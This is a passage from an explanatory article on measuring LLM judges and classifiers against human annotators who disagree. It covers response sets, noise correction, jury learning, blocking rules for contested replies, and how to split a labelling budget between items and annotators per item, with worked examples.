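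An example with two hypothetical LLM judges shows how the usual test can go wrong. Each judge rates the same reply many times, and its ratings vary somewhat at random.

| | Says "toxic" when forced | Finds "toxic" reasonable | Finds "not toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge X | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge Y | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Judge X rates each label reasonable exactly as often as people do, but it picks "toxic" when it accepts both. Scored on forced choices, Judge X looks badly wrong and Judge Y looks perfect. But a platform that wants to block every reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should block this reply, and only Judge X would block it.

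Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the last two columns, for instance by summing the squared differences. X then has an error of 0 and Y an error of 0.16. They tested this measure and many common ones on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each measure, they picked the judge that scored best and checked how well it could decide which outputs to block and estimate how common a property was.

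The version published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference compares nine commercial models and reports that judges chosen by the usual validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. An earlier version, with eight models, reported up to 30%. In the earlier version's toxicity example, Mistral Small was the best judge but ranked seventh on forced choices, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first. These models are old, and the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

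The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on an assumption about which labels human raters would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated a range of possibilities, using the range they had measured in the LLM judges. The key quantity is the chance that someone who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. In the worked example it is 40 out of 60, or 67%. In the earlier version, when this chance was below about 20% to 30%, judges chosen by KL divergence on ordinary forced choices were nearly as good as those chosen with response sets. The advantage of response sets grew as the chance increased. Finding out whether a given task has a serious problem therefore requires measuring this chance.

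Estimating how people turn response sets into forced choices may not take much work. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough, and that using the estimate to correct the remaining data worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. The correction assumes that raters choose in a fairly uniform way when more than one label seems right, which may not be true.

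Response sets have drawbacks too. They take raters more effort, and "reasonable" is a vague word. A lenient rater may tick both boxes on every difficult item, which would exaggerate the overlap that forced choice hides. When an organiser wants to know which of two answers people would choose, a forced choice is closer to the real decision.

### Removing noise and choosing a jury

Soft labels and response sets both count accidental clicks as opinions. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed separating accidental clicks from opinions before scoring a model. In Pastor and Oostdijk's summary, aggregated labels make it hard to distinguish a model's errors from disagreement among people.

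The idea is easiest to see with a constant slip rate, which an organiser can estimate from repeated items. If people give the opposite of their real opinion 5% of the time, she can correct the observed share of flags with Rogan and Gladen's formula, using 95% for both sensitivity and specificity:

share with the opinion = (observed share − 0.05) / 0.90

If 5% of annotators flagged a reply, the corrected share is zero, and the flags were probably all slips. If 30% flagged it, the corrected share is 28%. A classifier that passes both replies matches the settled opinion of everyone on the first but of only 72% of people on the second, yet it would get full marks for both on the usual test. The correction removes random slips but not misconceptions that annotators share.

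Even after removing noise from the labels, someone has to decide whose opinions count. If a system is scored against the average annotator, its score depends on who happened to sign up for the job. Gordon and colleagues introduced an alternative called jury learning in 2022. A model learns to predict each annotator's labels separately, and the developer chooses a panel of annotators whose predicted labels determine the output.

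Imagine a comment about a minority group that makes up 10% of a platform's users. The model predicts that 80% of the group's members and 45% of everyone else would flag it. A jury that mirrors the users gives

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 45% = 48.5%

and the comment stays up. A jury with equal numbers from each side gives 62.5%, and it comes down. The model's predictions are the same in both cases. Only the developer's choice of jury has changed, and she can state it openly.

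Stating the choice of jury doesn't make it fair, since a developer could try several juries and publish the one that gives the result she wanted. The method also depends on predicting accurately how the people on the jury would label. If the training data contains only a few members of the minority group, the model's predictions for the whole group may reflect only those few people's views. Describing a jury only by nationality or gender would also hide differences within each group, such as those among Bazaid and Zubiaga's three Moroccan annotators.

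### Whether an LLM judge can replace one annotator

When there is no single right label, researchers can test whether an LLM judge fits into a group of annotators as well as a person does, instead of measuring how often it is right. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculate alpha for a group of people who labelled the same items. They then replace one person's labels with the model's and recalculate alpha, repeating this for each person in turn.

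He and colleagues compare the values with an equivalence test, which initially assumes that the difference is larger than some margin. A low p-value is then evidence that the model and the person are interchangeable to within that margin. An ordinary significance test would be a poor choice, because a small sample often shows no significant difference even when a real one exists.

The model passed the test on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a dataset from political fact-checking (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result means that the test couldn't establish that the model was equivalent to a person, which doesn't show that the two behaved differently.

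The test is easiest to pass when people barely agree. If three people have an alpha of 0.10 and random labels replace one person's, alpha falls to roughly 0.03. With a margin of 0.10 and enough items, the random labels would pass. If alpha had started at 0.80, it would fall to about 0.27 and the random labels would easily fail. Tastes in films vary a lot, which may partly explain why the model's labels fit in with people's there.

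A stricter test would compare the model and the person item by item, leaving out one annotator and counting how often that person and the model each match the rest of the panel. But a model that always gave the most popular answer would outscore every dissenter on this test, and replacing people with it would remove the minority opinions that the organiser wanted to keep.

Passing either test also doesn't show that a model can replace the whole panel. One model among five annotators may look only slightly unusual. But five copies of it would mostly agree with one another, as the repeated answers in Zhang and Martinez's experiments did, so nearly every item would appear uncontested.

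### When a product has to make one decision

Someone who runs a chatbot may consider all this irrelevant, because the software must either show a reply or block it, however closely labellers are split. On this view, the majority label is the right target because it provides the decision the product needs.

That is fair for prescriptive labels, because every annotator should give the answer the written rule requires. Classifiers A and B would also make identical decisions at a cut-off of 50%, so a developer who will only use that cut-off gains little from knowing that A's probabilities are better.

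A product that needs one decision can still use a cut-off other than 50%. At 70%, A would show the reply that divided people 51–49, as the human shares imply it should, while B would block it. Both the cut-off and the question it applies to are policy choices. For the reply with a 40–20–40 split, four plausible rules give different results.

| Block the reply if | Share for this reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
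| more than half pick "toxic" when forced | 40%, if those who accept both pick "not toxic" | Shown |
| at least half find "toxic" reasonable | 80% | Blocked |
| at least half accept only "toxic" | 40% | Shown |
| at least a quarter accept only "toxic" | 40% | Blocked |

A service for children might choose the last rule, and a forum for adults might choose the third. Under the first rule, the raters who accept both labels decide the outcome, although they don't know what the product is for. Guerdan and colleagues argue for response sets mainly because these sets let whoever uses the judge decide how to treat replies that people could reasonably label either way.

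The earlier formula, 1 / (1 + k), can help to set the cut-off, but k needs a new definition because the share of people who find a contested reply toxic isn't the probability that something is wrong. Here, k is how many times worse it is for one person to see a reply they find toxic than for another to lose a reply they find acceptable. With k = 4, the cut-off is 20%. Labelling can't determine k, and some people would reject adding up harms in this way at all.

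Some developers would rather send contested replies to a human reviewer than choose a cut-off for them. This requires a model that can identify contested replies. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither soft-label models nor models of individual annotators could reliably identify the contested comments in their data, so many of those comments would never reach a reviewer.

A developer can at least publish a testable rule, such as "we block replies that at least 20% of adult users in Britain would call toxic". An outside group could then recruit its own panel of British adults, ask them the same question and check whether the system follows the rule. People who think that 20% is too low, or that the wrong users are being asked, would also have a specific rule to object to.

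## How many annotators each item needs

An outside group checking such a rule has to decide how many replies to test and how many people should label each one. With money for 1,000 labels, it could collect one label for each of 1,000 replies, or 100 labels for each of ten. In general, labelling N items K times each takes N × K labels. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the best split, mainly because they wanted different things from the labels.

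### One label per item is best for an average

Suppose people rate a chatbot's replies from 0 to 100 and the organiser wants the average rating. Her estimate is uncertain because some replies are better than others, and because people give the same reply different scores. If σ_b² is the variance between items and σ_w² is the variance of the labels within an item, then

variance of the average = σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N × K)

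The within-item part depends only on the total number of labels, so dividing a fixed number of labels differently among items doesn't change it. The between-item part shrinks only with more items. The table shows 1,000 labels with a standard deviation of 20 points between items and 30 points within them.

| Labels per item | Items | Between-item part | Within-item part | Standard error of the average |
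|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 40.0 | 0.9 | 6.4 points |

This assumes that items cost nothing. If preparing an item costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per item is

K = √(c × σ_w² / σ_b²)

For example, if a specialist writes each question for nine times the price of a label, K is √(9 × 900 / 400), or 4.5.

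Riley and colleagues used real ratings to test whether it is better to rate more documents once or fewer documents twice. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese translation systems, with three translators rating every document. The researchers drew many small evaluations from these ratings, some with one rating per document and others with two ratings per document but half as many documents. They then compared pairs of evaluations, counting how often every significant difference between systems in one evaluation had the same direction in the other. Rating more documents once consistently gave more stable rankings.

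Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit non-experts. Non-experts may disagree more, but according to the formula, more disagreement alone never makes repeated labels the better choice for estimating an average. The number of labels per item matters more when the organiser needs a reliable score for each item. Earlier research that Riley and colleagues cite found that a reliable score for a translation required at least 15 crowdworker ratings. Extra labels bring diminishing returns here too. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that, for essay scores, adding a second rater improved reliability more than adding a third or fourth.

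### Simulations that favour up to 100 labels

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) concluded that, for many common measures, even five to ten labels per item are too few to show that one model matches people's ratings better than another, and that as many as 100 can be better. No public dataset has enough labels per item to test this directly, so they fitted statistical distributions to seven real datasets and generated artificial labels.

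They also simulated two models. The perfect model's answers came from the same distribution as the people's labels, and the worse model's average on each item was off by a random amount. With errors of up to 0.1, a significant result took between 2,000 and 100,000 labels, depending on the dataset and the measure. The best K was 100 for six of the seven datasets, and 5 or 10 for the other.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method from scores to categorical labels. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result, and the best K at that budget. Accuracy here means matching people's most common label. Total variation compares the full distributions of labels, and is usually defined as half the Manhattan distance. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

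| What people labelled | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best K | Total variation: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
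| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

Eight comments are too few to test a real model on, and so is one tweet. Such small samples can be enough in the simulation because the worse model is equally likely to go wrong on any item. A real model might fail only on sarcastic comments, and a sample of eight could easily contain none.

The best K also depends on how one defines a reliable result. For total variation, on the same datasets and budgets, Pandita and colleagues got the smallest p-values with 40 to 240 labels per item but the narrowest confidence intervals with one to eight. They couldn't afford to collect new labels to check either answer.

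In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) use these results to advise organisers to add items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority. They say organisers who care about the range of opinion often need more than ten people per item. This seems a reasonable starting point, although it gives little guidance on how many items are too few.

### Why the studies disagree

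Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores, in which errors on individual items partly cancel out. A measure such as total variation instead compares a model with people item by item. Suppose people flag one reply 10% of the time and another 40% of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. The model's average is exactly right, but both predictions are wrong by 30 points. Detecting such an error in a single item requires many labels. If 30% of people would flag a reply, the observed share has a standard error of about 20 points with 5 labels, 9 points with 25 labels and 5 points with 100 labels.

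The simulations also tie the number of human labels to the number of answers from each model. In a simplified example, people's labels for an item have a standard deviation of 0.3, and so do the models' answers. Each model gives K answers per item, and its score is the distance between its average and the people's. The worse model's average is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.06. Every row uses 2,500 human labels.

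| Labels per item | Items | Perfect model's distance | Worse model's distance | Gap, in standard errors | Gap if the models' averages are known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.107 | 0.117 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

A gap of about two standard errors is enough for a significant result. Using 100 labels per item works best when the models answer only K times, but one or ten labels work better when the models' averages are known exactly. Asking a model the same question hundreds of times usually costs far less than paying hundreds of people, so collecting more answers from the models may remove some of the apparent need for more annotators.

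With few labels per item, the Manhattan distance rewards overconfidence no matter how many items there are, so cross-entropy is the safer score.

The number of labels an item needs also depends on how much annotators disagree. If everyone would give an item the same label, a second label adds no information. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so adding questions was the best use of the budget.

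### When the same people label many items

The calculations so far treat every label as if it came from a new person, but a strict annotator is strict on every item she labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real labels. All 123 raters in DICES rated every conversation, so the researchers could keep each person's labels together. For comparison, they also drew raters separately for each conversation, which ignores each rater's tendencies.

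With 1,000 labels and mean absolute error as the measure, the best K was 40 when the analysis ignored annotators' habits and 100 when it included them. A K of 100 was the highest tested and leaves only ten conversations. The best K for accuracy stayed at 40, but including habits made significant results harder to get on every measure. In the toxicity data, where each group of people had labelled a batch of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed when accuracy was the measure from 500 to 2,500.

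When the researchers kept raters together, the same K people labelled every conversation, so K was also the total number of people. The higher best K may therefore show that an evaluation needs more people, which doesn't have to mean more labels per item. An organiser can give different items to different people. If R people do equal amounts of work, then

variance of the average = σ_b² / N + σ_a² / R + σ_e² / (N × K)

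where σ_a² is the variance in how strict people are, and σ_e² is the rest of the within-item variance. The table again uses 1,000 labels. Of the within-item variance of 900, it assumes that 100 comes from strictness.

| Who labels what | Labels per item | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people label the same 100 items | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 10 people label 100 different items each | 1 | 3.3 points |
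| 100 people label the same 10 items | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 100 people label 10 different items each | 1 | 1.5 points |

With only ten people, even a million items would leave a standard error of more than three points.

An annotator's general strictness cancels out when each annotator rates every system in a comparison, but a preference for one system's style does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about LLM judges. Only adding judges reduces the error from such preferences; adding items does not.

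### A budget of 72 cents

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, show how to make these choices with a small pilot. They studied neurons, the small units inside an image-recognition network. An explanation such as "lizard" is good if the neuron responds strongly to images that contain a lizard and weakly to others. They measured this with a correlation, so they needed people to say which images contain a lizard.

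Having three people label every image in the collection would have cost about $600 per explanation. When the explanation is "lizard", for example, most images contain no lizard, so the researchers mainly selected images that activated the neuron and that a cheap image model classified as containing one. They then weighted the results to correct for the uneven selection. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than choosing images at random.

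In the pilot, nine Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 300 images for five neurons. About 13% of their labels were wrong. By repeatedly drawing smaller samples from these labels, the researchers could compare designs at the same cost. They chose 90 images per neuron with two workers each. Workers earned $0.06 for 15 images, so each label cost $0.004:

90 × 2 × $0.004 = $0.72

The expected error in the correlation was about 16% of its true value, or about 12% when the image model's opinion also counted.

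To combine the two labels, the researchers used Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of images contain a lizard and workers are wrong 13% of the time. If both workers see a lizard, the probability that there is one is

(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 31%

If the image model's initial probability estimate were 50%, two positive labels would raise it to 98%. This explains why one worker per image was enough when the researchers used the model's estimate, while two were better without it. They used two because they wanted good results from both methods.

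The whole study evaluated 1,000 explanations for $720. At the same price per label, the pilot would have cost about $54. The pilot's five neurons all had clear concepts, so the expected errors are probably too low for neurons with vaguer concepts. Because Mechanical Turk has closed, anyone copying the design would need to measure the error rate and price of another workforce.

### Choosing N and K from a pilot

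An organiser can make the same choices for chatbot answers in five steps.

1. Decide what the labels are for. An average or a ranking usually calls for one label per item. A reliable label for each item, or the range of opinion about it, calls for more.

2. Run a pilot in which everyone labels the same items, for example ten people and 50 items. Chew and colleagues point out that this kind of overlap makes it easier to separate differences between items from differences between annotators.

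3. Estimate the variances. Suppose the item averages have a variance of 480 and the annotators' averages have a variance of 116. After allowing for both, the remaining variance is 800. Each item average still contains a tenth of that remainder and each annotator's average a fiftieth, so σ_b² is 480 − 80 = 400 and σ_a² is 116 − 16 = 100.

4. Choose K, then N and the number of people. For an average, these pilot figures lead to the table of four designs, where 100 people with ten different items each give a standard error of 1.5 points. For the share of people who would flag a particular reply, the number of labels needed is p(1 − p) divided by the square of the acceptable standard error. At an even split, that means 25 labels for a standard error of 10 points and 100 for 5 points.

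5. Test the plan by resampling the pilot. The organiser draws items and people at random, keeps each person's labels together, and checks how often the conclusion changes. Korn and Welty's team has published its simulator for planning larger studies. No simulation can reveal opinions that nobody in the pilot held, so ten people are a poor guide to what 100 would say.

Even if the plan is to collect one label per item, the organiser should have several people label perhaps 100 of the items. Otherwise she can't tell whether annotators disagree more than they did in the pilot.
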